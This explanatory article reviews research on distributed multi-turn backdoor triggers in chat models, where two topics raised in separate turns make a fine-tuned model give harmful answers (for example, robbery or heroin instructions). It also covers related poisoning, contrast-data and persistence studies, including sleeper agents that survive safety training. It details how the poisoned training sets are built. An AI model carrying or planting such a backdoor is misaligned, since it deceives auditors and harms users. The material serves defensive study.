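# Distributed multi-turn backdoor triggers in chat models (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024)

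## Backdoors in language models before the multi-turn attack

A distributed multi-turn backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a chat model that appears only after two or more chosen topics have come up in separate messages of one conversation. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, built such backdoors into small, freely available chat models by fine-tuning them. In one set-up, the two topics are banks and robbery. The model refuses if a user asks only how to commit a robbery, but gives instructions if the user has first asked an innocent question about banking and received an innocent answer.

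### Fine-tuning, poisoning and the chat format

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with the answer they want, until the model is likely to give answers of that kind. Chat models learn to refuse dangerous requests during fine-tuning.

Good training examples are expensive to write, so developers collect them from public datasets, paid annotators and their own users' requests. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that this lets outsiders submit examples too. Data poisoning means adding examples to a training set to teach the model something its developer does not want. It can be used to plant a backdoor, which is a trained behaviour that appears only when the model's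 input contains a particular trigger. On other inputs the model behaves as it should, so a developer who tests it without knowing the trigger will probably find nothing wrong.

What counts as "its input" matters a good deal for chat models. Before each reply the model receives the whole conversation so far, and not just the latest message. If x stands for the user's messages and y for the model's replies, the input in turn i is

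hᵢ = (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁, xᵢ).

A question about banks in the first message is still in the model's input when the user changes the subject in the fourth, so training can make the model's fourth reply depend on it. Later attacks exploit the multi-turn format in other ways. For example, the backdoor in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) depends on the turn number, regardless of what the user has written.

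### The threat model

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described how a backdoor reaches the user of an image classifier, and the account has changed little since. A user downloads a trained model from a public repository, finds that it is accurate on test data and retrains it for their own task. Hao and colleagues apply the same account to chat models. Most organisations cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so they adopt one from a third party, who may be the attacker.

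*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to plant a backdoor. An attacker can publish a poisoned dataset and wait for somebody to train on it, or publish a trained model that already contains the backdoor. Hao and colleagues describe their method as data poisoning, but their experiments fit the second route better, because their attacker chooses both the clean and the poisoned training data and runs the training. An attacker who could only add a few conversations to another company's data would have much less control over the result.

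The downstream user will ask the model harmful questions to see whether it refuses, and may re-align it by fine-tuning it further on ordinary helpful and harmless conversations. These precautions work against tampering cruder than a backdoor. Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat on 87 harmful questions with answers. This raised the share of harmful questions it answered in their main test set from 0% to 96.7%. But any audit would expose such a model at once, and a short re-alignment brought the figure back to 0%.

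Cao and colleagues set three goals for a backdoor. It should work on harmful questions that were not in the training data, go unnoticed in a safety audit, and survive re-alignment. Researchers usually measure the first with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test conversations containing the complete trigger in which the model behaves as the attacker intended. They measure the second with the refusal rate, the share of harmful questions without the complete trigger that the model answers safely. For the third, they measure the ASR again after re-alignment.

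In some backdoor attacks, an ordinary user supplies the trigger without knowing it. Wan and colleagues, for example, had in mind a user who happens to mention a politician. Hao and colleagues had in mind an attacker who supplies the triggers deliberately. The final version of their paper, Yang, Hao and Lin (2025), *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, states explicitly that the triggers are "known and injected by attackers only". The attacker opens a conversation with the deployed model, raises the first topic, then the second, and gets the harmful answer.

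This attacker is slightly odd, because anyone able to build the poisoned model already has a model that will answer the question. The attacker presumably gains by making somebody else's service produce the answer, and by any damage this does to the people who run it. Yang and colleagues warn of great harm to downstream users but do not examine the attacker's motive. The mechanism also does not check who is typing, so a stranger who raised banks and robbery, both common subjects, in the right order could set off the backdoor by accident.

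### Earlier triggers

The trigger in *BadNets* was a visible mark. Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign classifier that took a stop sign for a speed-limit sign if it carried a sticker, with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy on unmarked signs. (The name has since drifted. Language researchers use "BadNet" for a baseline attack that inserts rare tokens such as "cf" into text, and Zhou and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with those tokens, but its experiments used images.)

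In language models, the trigger was a piece of text instead of a sticker. Wan and colleagues showed that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model produce wrong outputs when it saw a phrase such as "James Bond". For example, a model checking texts for hostility would label a hostile text as harmless if it mentioned him. The trigger also worked on tasks that they had not poisoned. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, changed only the instruction that came with each text, not the text or its label. The whole rewritten instruction served as the trigger, and the best versions succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. Cao and colleagues targeted safety training. When they added fixed words or sentences to a harmful question, the model answered it instead of refusing.

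Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, introduced the trigger scenario, a topic that serves as a trigger in place of a fixed word or phrase. In one case the topic was Joe Biden, and the model responded to any discussion of him as if the user had also asked it to describe him negatively. Fifty-two poisoned examples, 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative responses about Biden from 0% to 40%. The victims are ordinary users, who set off the backdoor by asking about the subject. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is strictly "targeted poisoning" and that they use the word "backdoor" loosely, a usage that has persisted.

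A separate line of work divided the trigger into several parts. An early example is the SOS attack on text classifiers, which Yang and Lin developed with other colleagues in 2021. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes how the attacker chooses several trigger words and trains the classifier to misclassify a text only if it contains all of them. The attacker does this partly by including training texts that contain all the words but one, with their correct labels.

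Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, spread the parts of the trigger over different components of a prompt. In a task that asked a model to name the emotion in a message, they put the word "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message. When both words were present, the model answered "joy" whatever emotion the message expressed. With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack reached an ASR of 100% on a seven-billion-parameter model. A partial trigger (some but not all of the parts) activated the backdoor in about 2% of cases or fewer.

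That low figure depended on contrast data, which are training examples that pair a partial trigger, or none, with a normal answer so that the model learns when not to fire. Huang and colleagues needed more of this data than they had expected. They first supplied examples with one trigger word missing, but the model still fired when both words appeared in the same component, a placement absent from the training data. They also had to add examples with the words in the wrong places. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggests why clean examples can matter so much to a backdoor. If every example of a task is poisoned, the model can learn to associate the odd behaviour with the task. Clean examples of the same task make the trigger a better predictor of that behaviour.

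Of these papers, the one by Huang and colleagues is the most closely related to the multi-turn attack. They posted it six months before Hao and colleagues posted theirs, and neither version of the multi-turn paper cites it.

### Two complaints about the older triggers

Hao and colleagues criticized fixed words and single topics as triggers for different reasons. They said fixed words are easy to notice. Their example, taken from Cao and colleagues, is a harmful question followed by "prices percent figure". People don't normally write like that, so a person or a filter could spot the added words.

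The complaint is fair for that trigger but less fair for some of the others they group with it. "James Bond" fits in a message about films, and Xu and colleagues wrote most of their poisoned instructions to look like sensible descriptions of the task.

Single-topic triggers look natural, but Hao and colleagues argue that further training easily removes the backdoor. If the trigger is any question about robbery, a downstream user who re-aligns the model will probably train it on a broad set of harmful questions paired with refusals. Some of those questions will be about robbery, and each one directly contradicts the backdoor. The argument is plausible, and the paper's comparison on its smallest model supports it.

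Their opening diagram labels the fixed-word trigger "persistent", but the results of Cao and colleagues for the same words do not support this. On Llama-2-7b-chat, "prices percent figure" began with an ASR of 94.7%, which fell to 42% after a light re-alignment and 2% after a longer one. A much longer trigger, a passage of Shakespeare wrapped around the question, still had an ASR of 92% after the longer re-alignment. Only an even heavier re-alignment, which also made the model's ordinary answers worse, reduced this to 25.3%.

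Cao and colleagues traced the difference to the model's internal activity. With the short trigger, activity in the middle layers was similar to that for the question alone (a cosine similarity of 0.87 at layer 20, where 1 means an identical pattern), so training the model to refuse plain questions carried over to questions with the trigger. With the long passage, the similarity was 0.46. The backdoor's persistence therefore depended on which words the attacker used and how many.

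### What the multi-turn attack added

Hao and colleagues kept Yan and colleagues' idea of using a topic as the trigger, but used two topics in two different user turns. This is a distributed trigger, meaning that its parts are placed in different user turns and must all appear before the backdoor activates. They expected this to address both complaints. Each message is an ordinary question with nothing added, so no single message looks tampered with. A downstream user's data may well contain refusals about robbery, but it is much less likely to contain conversations that combine the attacker's two topics.

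Each part of the distributed trigger that Hao and colleagues used is a whole topic, and any question on that topic will serve. In the bank-and-robbery version, the first part could be a question about cash machines or one about joint accounts. The trigger is not a secret phrase split across messages for the model to join up. Spreading inserted trigger words over the turns is closer to what Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) did a few months later in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*.

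Hao and colleagues tested two kinds of topic pairs. The first combines a harmless topic with a harmful one, such as banks and robbery. The second combines two harmful topics, robbery and drugs, and the model should refuse the first harmful question and answer the second.

"Hao et al. (2024)" and "Yang et al. (2025)" are two versions of the same study. Hao, Yang and Lin posted the first to the preprint server arXiv in April 2024, with results for two models, TinyLlama-Chat-1.1B and Vicuna-7B (the numbers give their size in billions of parameters). The second appeared in January 2025 in the proceedings of COLING, the International Conference on Computational Linguistics. It has the same title and authors, but Yang's name comes first; both versions credit Hao and Yang with equal contributions. The COLING version adds a third model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and leaves the main results for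 the first two unchanged.

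## How the training data makes the backdoor depend on two turns

Hao and colleagues create the backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning. They do not change the model's architecture or the way training scores its answers, so the model learns when to misbehave only from the conversations chosen for training.

### The attack in symbols

For a model that answers one prompt at a time, write the reply as y = f(x | θ), where θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A backdoor attacker replaces x with a version x* that contains the trigger, and trains θ so that f(x* | θ) is the reply they want. In a chat model the whole history hᵢ takes the place of x, which gives the attacker several user messages to work with. Let S* be the set of earlier turns that carry a part of the trigger. The poisoned history is

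hᵢ* = (x̂₁, …, x̂ᵢ₋₁, xᵢ*), where x̂ⱼ = xⱼ* if j is in S*, and x̂ⱼ = xⱼ if not.

The current message xᵢ* always contains part of the trigger, because the attacker wants the backdoor to fire in the reply to that message. If S* is empty, the whole trigger is in that message, as in the older attacks; otherwise, the trigger is distributed across turns.

The model's replies are also part of the history, but Hao and colleagues leave them out of the formula. They assume the attacker cannot write those replies, and they want every reply before the last to be normal, so only the final answer changes. The assumption is reasonable for their attack, but an attacker can still influence what the model writes. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a word in one of the model's earlier answers. The attacker asks a question that the model is likely to use the word in answering.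 "Dormant" works well because it is rare in everyday chat but fits answers about volcanoes, bank accounts and biology.

Hao and colleagues argue that the multi-turn format gives attackers many more triggers to choose from. A history combines one possible message from each turn (a Cartesian product), and the attacker can poison any combination. Suppose a conversation has N user turns and the trigger has M topics, one of which must come in the last turn. There are C(N−1, M−1) ways to choose turns for the other topics and M! ways to order the topics. Two topics in a five-turn conversation can therefore appear in 4 × 2 = 8 arrangements, and three topics in a ten-turn conversation in 36 × 6 = 216.

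These counts somewhat overstate how hard the backdoor is for a defender to find. In the published algorithm, the attacker takes some clean conversations and picks M user turns in each at random, always including the last. The attacker rewrites each of those messages to fit one of the chosen topics and replaces the final answer with a harmful one, but leaves the earlier answers unchanged. The model is then fine-tuned on the clean and poisoned conversations together. Choosing the turns at random teaches the model to ignore where the earlier topics appeared, so the backdoor should respond to many arrangements, and a defender needs to find only one.

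The experiments use the simplest case, M = 2. (The paper states that M must be less than N, but its own examples have two user turns and a trigger in both.)

### Two pairs of topics

In the paper's illustration of the robbery-and-drugs pair, the user asks how to commit a robbery and the model refuses. The user then asks how to make heroin, and the model complies. In the notation above, i = 2 and S* = {1}. If the user had asked about heroin first, the history would have contained only a partial trigger and the model should have refused.

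In the example for banks and robbery, the user asks how to deposit money at a cash machine and gets a helpful answer. The user then asks how to steal money from a cashier, and the model complies. As the example suggests, Hao and colleagues use "robbery" to mean theft in general. The robbery question always comes last in this setting.

Hao and colleagues took an existing conversation on one topic and appended a question and answer on the other, although their algorithm describes rewriting messages. For robbery and drugs, the existing conversation was a harmful question with a safe answer. For banks and robbery, it was a chat about banks from UltraChat_200k, a public collection of conversations. They obtained the harmful answers by jailbreaking Alpaca, an early instruction-following model.

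### What went into the training set

| Part of the training set | Conversations | Replies the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Both topics (poisoned) | 2,000 | Normal at first, then harmful on the second topic |
| One harmful trigger topic alone | 2,000 | Safe |
| Other harmful questions | 10,000 | Refusals |
| Ordinary requests | 10,000 | Helpful |

The poisoned conversations make up 2,000 of 24,000, or 8.3%, assuming the single-topic part contains 2,000 conversations. The paper describes 2,000 for each harmful topic, which would make 4,000 for robbery and drugs together and lower the poisoned share to 7.7%. However, the totals in a later experiment (14,000 to 44,000) add up only if the two topics had 2,000 in all.

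Either way, the poisoned share is large. Yan and colleagues needed 0.1% for their Biden backdoor, though they wanted a milder effect. An attacker who runs the training can poison 8% of the data, and the model is trained on the whole set four times.

The poisoned conversations teach the model to give harmful answers, and on their own they would probably weaken its refusals far too broadly. Cao and colleagues removed a model's refusals almost completely with 87 answered questions, and this training set has 2,000. The 10,000 general refusals counteract this effect. Without them, the model might answer harmful questions of every kind, and the downstream user's first safety check would reveal the problem. The helpful conversations keep the model useful on harmless requests despite all the refusals in the rest of the set.

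The single-topic conversations pair a partial trigger with a safe answer, like the contrast data that Huang and colleagues used. In the robbery-and-drugs setting, the poisoned conversations also provide some contrast, because each contains a first harmful question with a safe answer, but this helps only if training covers every reply in a conversation and not just the last. In the banking setting, the first question is harmless, so the model has to learn from the clean data to refuse a robbery question when it appears alone.

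Hao and colleagues did not test the effect of removing each of these parts, so the account above is their reasoning, not a measured result. The nearest measurement comes from *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, in which Lu and colleagues trained models to produce a fixed sentence from the ninth turn onward. They changed how answers were scored during training, not the stored data. Two of the terms they added to the score rewarded normal behaviour on the other turns. The model Qwen3-4B behaved normally on 99.99% of those turns with the full score, but on only 5.61% without the two terms. It still produced the sentence on the intended turns, but also on nearly all the others.

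### How clean examples can strengthen a backdoor

Contrast data can make a backdoor appear as well as limit when it fires. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke and colleagues found poisoned data that had no visible effect until they added clean data to it. They instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German, and the copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

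The extra training time does not explain this. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture, the model still produced no German. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the rate was again 0%.

Oddly, number lists can pass on a habit of speaking German. Researchers call this subliminal learning, but the effect of clean data does not depend on it. Clarke and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to name birds, using obsolete 19th-century names whenever the user was Michael. When trained on the 600 obsolete examples alone, the model used a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael's unrelated questions. Adding 20,000 modern bird names raised this to 71.9%.

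They explain the pattern with a simple regression on two features, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael, which always occur together in the poisoned data. The regression includes a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. This penalty favours the task, which is a much larger feature than a single name and so needs only a small adjustment. The model therefore learns to associate German with number lists, and no German appears in ordinary chat. Adding clean lists to the training data shifts the association to the name.

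In symbols, the share of the trait that appears on triggered chat prompts is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how strongly the penalty discourages attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With those values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

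Clarke and colleagues did not test the attack by Hao and colleagues, which differs from theirs in an important way. Their number lists contain no German, whereas the poisoned conversations in Hao and colleagues' attack contain harmful answers to the kind of question the attacker will ask later. A model would almost certainly learn to give those answers without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues show the difference in an experiment with handwritten digits, where they put a white patch on images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The classifier then read patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, with or without clean data. For other patched digits, such as 5 and 6, adding clean data raised the rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. They also point out that earlier attacks with partial-trigger examples, including the one by Huang and colleagues, used clean data to make the backdoor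 more specific, and that the model could learn the behaviour without it.

Only the part of their explanation about features that always occur together applies here. If two features are both present whenever the model gives a harmful answer, and no contrast example contains one without the other, the model may rely on either.

### Is the backdoor tied to its topics?

In the banking setting, every poisoned conversation has a robbery question that follows a chat about banks. These examples also fit a broader trigger, in which the robbery question follows a chat about any topic. To make the model depend on banks in particular, the training set would need conversations in which the user talks about cooking or football, then asks about robbery, and gets a refusal. Hao and colleagues do not describe any such conversations.

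The refusals in Hao and colleagues' training data may not even include harmful questions in later turns. They came from a public dataset by the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes how its staff built a closely related dataset. They had a model answer a harmful question, criticise its answer and revise it, then paired the original question with the revised answer for fine-tuning. Each example was therefore a single exchange. The refusals Hao and colleagues used may differ, since their paper does not give the number of turns. But if those refusals were all single exchanges too, the training set had no refusals of harmful questions after a harmless chat. The model could then fit the training set with a much cruder rule, which is to refuse harmful questions in the first turn and answer them in later turns.

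For robbery and drugs, the crude rule would be slightly different. The model would refuse the first harmful question and answer the second, whatever the two are about.

Models can learn rules of this kind. The models that Lu and colleagues trained produced the planted sentence on an average of 98.1% of the intended turns, whatever the user was discussing. In one of these models, they also varied the length of the preceding text and found that the behavior depended on the turn number rather than the length. However, they trained for this deliberately, so their result does not show that Hao and colleagues' models learned such a rule. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, gives a more general reason for doubt. In its experiments, the effects of poisoning could extend to triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data.

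However, topics are easy for a language model to recognise, and 2,000 conversations about banks are a strong signal. After training, the subject of banks may well make a harmful answer more likely, with other subjects having a weaker effect.

Hao and colleagues could have settled the matter with a few hundred test conversations that put a different harmless topic before the robbery question, or used two harmful topics other than robbery and drugs. They report neither test. They also don't report reversing the order of robbery and drugs, although Tong and colleagues did reverse the order of their inserted words. The refusal rates in the paper cannot replace these tests if the harmful questions used to measure them also came first in their conversations.

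The backdoor is harder to find if it depends on the topic of banks, because an auditor has to guess that topic. If any harmless opening will do, an auditor or any user could find it by making small talk before asking a harmful question.

An attacker could tie the backdoor more closely to its topics by adding refusals for the missing combinations, such as cooking then robbery, or banks then drugs. The number of refusals needed would grow quickly with the number of topics, because a trigger with M topics has 2ᴹ − 2 partial triggers. That is 2 for two topics, 6 for three and 30 for five, not counting different orders or unrelated topics. Hao, Yang and Lin mention this problem among the paper's limitations, and expect that longer triggers would need more contrast data and that the resulting backdoor would be harder to build but better concealed.

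## What the experiments found

Hao and colleagues compared three versions of each of their three chat models. They fine-tuned the clean version on all the training data except the poisoned conversations, and the backdoored version on the whole set. To simulate a downstream user, they then made the re-aligned version by fine-tuning the backdoored version again on 10,000 new helpful conversations and 10,000 new refusals.

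### How they scored the models

Each measure had its own 100 test items, and GPT-4 graded the answers. In the robbery-and-drugs setting, the attack counted as successful only if the model answered the first question safely and the second harmfully. A model that had stopped refusing harmful requests would answer both questions harmfully and score zero. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore measures whether the backdoor stays inactive until the second topic appears and whether it then activates. In the banking setting, the model had to answer the bank question normally and the robbery question harmfully.

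The instructions to GPT-4 defined an answer as safe if it did not directly answer the harmful question, or if it warned about the legal or ethical risks. Read literally, this definition counts even a complete answer to the harmful question as safe if it includes a warning. Any such answers would raise the refusal rates and lower the ASR.

GPT-4 also did not assess whether a harmful answer would work. The models had learned their harmful answers from Alpaca, which was not a strong model, so an ASR of 90% does not mean that 90% of the answers would have helped a criminal. Hao and colleagues do not report comparing GPT-4's judgments with human ones.

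### Attack success and ordinary behaviour

| Trigger topics | Model | Clean ASR | Backdoored ASR | Re-aligned ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and drugs | TinyLlama-Chat-1.1B | 18% | 76% | 65% |
| Robbery and drugs | Vicuna-7B | 12% | 94% | 72% |
| Robbery and drugs | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4% | 89% | 63% |
| Banks, then robbery | TinyLlama-Chat-1.1B | 8% | 86% | 69% |
| Banks, then robbery | Vicuna-7B | 3% | 93% | 71% |
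| Banks, then robbery | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7% | 90% | 60% |

The backdoor worked on all three models. The clean figures are above zero because a model without a backdoor also sometimes refuses one harmful question and answers the next. Clean TinyLlama did this in 18% of the robbery-and-drugs conversations, although it gave unsafe answers to only 5% of questions on the trigger topics when they were asked alone. Training on the poisoned data raised the 18% to 76%, an increase of about 58 percentage points.

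The backdoored models still refused most harmful questions when the complete trigger was absent. They refused 88% to 98%, compared with 94% to 97% for the clean models. TinyLlama with the banking backdoor had the lowest rate, on 100 questions about a harmful trigger topic alone. It gave 12 unsafe answers, while the clean version gave 5 on the same questions. A downstream user would have no clean version to compare it with.

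The backdoors hardly changed the quality of answers to ordinary requests. GPT-4 rated the answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and the backdoored models averaged at most 0.44 points below the clean models. The largest drop was again on TinyLlama with the banking backdoor, from 7.57 to 7.13.

### Re-alignment weakened the backdoor but did not remove it

Re-alignment lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in all six cases, by 11 to 30 percentage points, to between 60% and 72%. The refusal rate for questions on one trigger topic rose in every case, to between 93% and 98%. A user who compared the model before and after re-alignment would conclude that it had become slightly safer, even though the backdoor still worked in most attempts.

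To test whether the second topic made the difference, Hao and colleagues also gave TinyLlama a single-topic backdoor, modelled on the work of Yan and colleagues and triggered by any robbery question. Re-alignment cut this backdoor's attack success rate from 78% to 10%, but lowered that of the robbery-and-drugs backdoor on the same model only from 76% to 65%. The single-topic backdoor was also easier to notice, since the model refused only 86% of other harmful questions, against 94% with the two-topic version.

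They then varied the amount of data, again on TinyLlama with robbery and drugs. They combined four sizes of poisoned training set, from 14,000 to 44,000 conversations, with four sizes of re-alignment set, from 10,000 to 40,000. The ASR stayed above 50% in all 16 combinations. Larger training sets generally made the backdoor more persistent, even though the number of poisoned conversations stayed at 2,000 and their share fell from 14% to under 5%. The added conversations were refusals and helpful answers of the kind used in re-alignment, so the model had less left to learn from re-alignment.

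A downstream user would probably not use the attacker's data sources. When Hao and colleagues re-aligned TinyLlama on HH-RLHF, a different public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the attack success rate was 59% for robbery and drugs, compared with 65% using data from the original sources. For banks and robbery, it was 55%, compared with 69%.

### How much could be chance

A hundred test items give only a rough estimate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests of this size, and recommended alternatives that include the Wilson interval. If a fraction p of n items succeed, the 95% Wilson interval is

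(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For n = 100, the confidence interval is about 67% to 83% for an ASR of 76% and about 55% to 74% for an ASR of 65%. If the two results came from independent samples, the difference between them could be anything from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of about 24, so the drop could be noise. The single-topic result is much clearer, because its ASR of 10% after re-alignment has an interval of about 6% to 17%, far below the interval for 65%.

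The samples were not independent, because both versions of the model faced the same 100 conversations. Bowyer and colleagues describe how to analyse paired results like these by looking at the change on each item. If re-alignment had stopped the backdoor in 18 conversations and started it in 7, the net fall would also be 11, and a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If many more conversations had changed in both directions, the same net fall could easily arise by chance. Hao and colleagues published only the totals, so readers cannot tell which happened.

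Re-alignment lowered the rates in all six cases. The smallest fall, from 76% to 65%, was in the comparison with a single topic. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the banking backdoor's rate fell much further, from 90% (interval 83% to 94%) to 60% (50% to 69%). Yang and colleagues say that the rates "decrease a bit", which understates this fall.

All these intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test conversations. Retraining the same model with the data in a different order could also change the result, but Hao and colleagues give one figure per model, with no sign of repeated runs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, repeated each of their fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five times and highlighted the median.

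### Why re-alignment left so much of it

Yang and colleagues give two explanations. First, the attacker has already trained the model on general refusals and helpful answers, so re-alignment starts with a low loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and changes the model's parameters very little. Second, as they originally argued, the downstream user's data is unlikely to combine the two topics.

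A low starting loss probably isn't enough for a backdoor to survive re-alignment. An attacker can include general refusals with a single-topic backdoor too, and that backdoor still collapsed. The important difference is that robbery refusals in the re-alignment data contradict the single-topic backdoor, while the two-topic model already refuses a robbery question asked alone, so it learns nothing new from them.

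If this is right, the backdoor should be easy to remove with data that contradicts it. Re-aligning the model on conversations that contain both topics and end in a refusal would test this, but the study did not do so. An ASR of around 10% afterwards would mean that the two-topic backdoor is no harder to remove than a single-topic one, and that it survives because ordinary re-alignment data does not contradict it.

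A downstream user who does not know the topics cannot deliberately assemble that data, but they could include refusals of many kinds of harmful questions late in a conversation. If the model has learned the cruder rule of answering harmful questions after the first turn, this might remove the backdoor even if no one discovers the topics.

### Two topics or two turns?

Yang and colleagues present persistence as an advantage of multi-turn attacks, but their comparison changed both the number of topics and the number of turns. The single-topic backdoor had one topic in one turn, while the distributed backdoor had two topics in two turns. An experiment in their appendix helps to separate these effects by putting both topics into one message. They joined a question about banks to a question about robbery and trained the model to answer both parts.

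Hao, Yang and Lin also tested the backdoor on two models built to follow single instructions. The attack success rate was 80% on TinyAlpaca-1.1B and 81% on Alpaca-2-7B, compared with 22% and 18% for the clean models. After re-alignment it fell to 76% and 74%, which are smaller drops than any of the six in the multi-turn experiments. The backdoor can therefore persist without the topics being spread over turns, and the combination of topics is the more likely cause of its persistence.

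Other work fits this reading. Tong and colleagues found that their models learned a combination of inserted words regardless of which user turns contained them. Cao and colleagues used a long passage of Shakespeare as a trigger, and it survived re-alignment even though it was in a single message. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Cao and colleagues' long triggers also lasted through several rounds of re-alignment on GPT-3.5-Turbo, while short ones were nearly useless after the first. Ordinary re-alignment data is unlikely to contain either a page of Shakespeare around a harmful question or a question about banks joined to one about robbery.

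The single-message experiment was much smaller. Its training set had 1,200 examples, 300 of them poisoned, and its re-alignment set had another 1,200, where the main experiments used 20,000. At the stated batch sizes, four passes through the smaller re-alignment set come to 150 updates, compared with about 310 for TinyLlama and 625 for the larger models in the main experiments. Re-alignment with fewer updates would leave more of any backdoor in place. Hao and colleagues did not re-align a model with a single-topic backdoor on the same 1,200 examples, so they cannot rule out that this backdoor would have survived as well.

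The models were also less safe even without the backdoor, refusing only 65% and 75% of general harmful questions. The backdoor lowered these rates to 54% and 63%. The experiment is good evidence that a two-topic backdoor can persist in one message, but it doesn't reliably show whether using one message or two makes the backdoor last longer.

Separate turns make the messages more natural. Hao and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to compare each harmful question with the combined message. The average similarity was 0.63, where 1 means identical. They report 1.00 for the multi-turn attack, but this is true by definition because the harmful question is the only text in its turn.

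### Persistence in other studies

Three months before the multi-turn paper, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family could survive standard safety training. Souly and colleagues write that the backdoors were most persistent in larger models and models with hidden reasoning, and that further supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

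Hao and colleagues used small models and supervised fine-tuning, so an ASR of 60% or more after re-alignment is a fairly strong result. Souly and colleagues produced less durable backdoors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions followed by three Latin-sounding words, then continued training on up to 100,000 ordinary harmless examples. The ASR fell almost to zero, even though this later data contained no harmful questions.

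In another experiment, Hao, Yang and Lin gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a backdoor that made it reply in German, then trained it to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples were enough to bring the attack success rate below 30%.

These results do not contradict those of Hao and colleagues, because the triggers and the training differed. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, so their clean training updated the model more often and in larger steps. They also mixed far fewer general refusals into the poisoned data. Still, the comparison shows that persistence depends heavily on both the poisoned and the clean training, so the 60% figure may not hold for two-topic triggers in general.

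### Model size

In the April 2024 version, Hao and colleagues concluded that larger models may be more vulnerable to backdoors, and predicted that the problem would worsen as chat models grew. They had compared only two models, TinyLlama and the larger Vicuna. The attack success rate for the robbery and drugs backdoor rose from 76% on TinyLlama to 94% on Vicuna before re-alignment, and from 65% to 72% after it. The rise was smaller for the banking backdoor. They suggested that larger models memorise the backdoor more easily and retain it for longer.

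Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not continue the trend. Its ASR was slightly below Vicuna's before re-alignment and below TinyLlama's in both settings afterward. In the COLING version, Yang and colleagues removed the discussion of size from the main results but kept a milder remark in the limitations that the harm "may become more pronounced" with scale.

The backdoors were actually less persistent in the larger models. For robbery and drugs, the attack success rate after re-alignment was 86% of its earlier value on TinyLlama, 77% on Vicuna and 71% on Llama. For banks and robbery, the proportions were 80%, 76% and 67%. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size in either direction, because the three models come from different developers and had different training, and Llama's fine-tuning used a lower learning rate.

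Larger studies mostly support the original prediction. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on poisoned data and found that larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. The Gemma 2 series showed the opposite pattern, and the paper called its evidence on backdoors in particular "inconclusive but suggestive". *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of one model design, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and found that backdoors planted in the initial training survived later clean training better in the larger models.

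Souly and colleagues tested how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training data. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number needed also changed little as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

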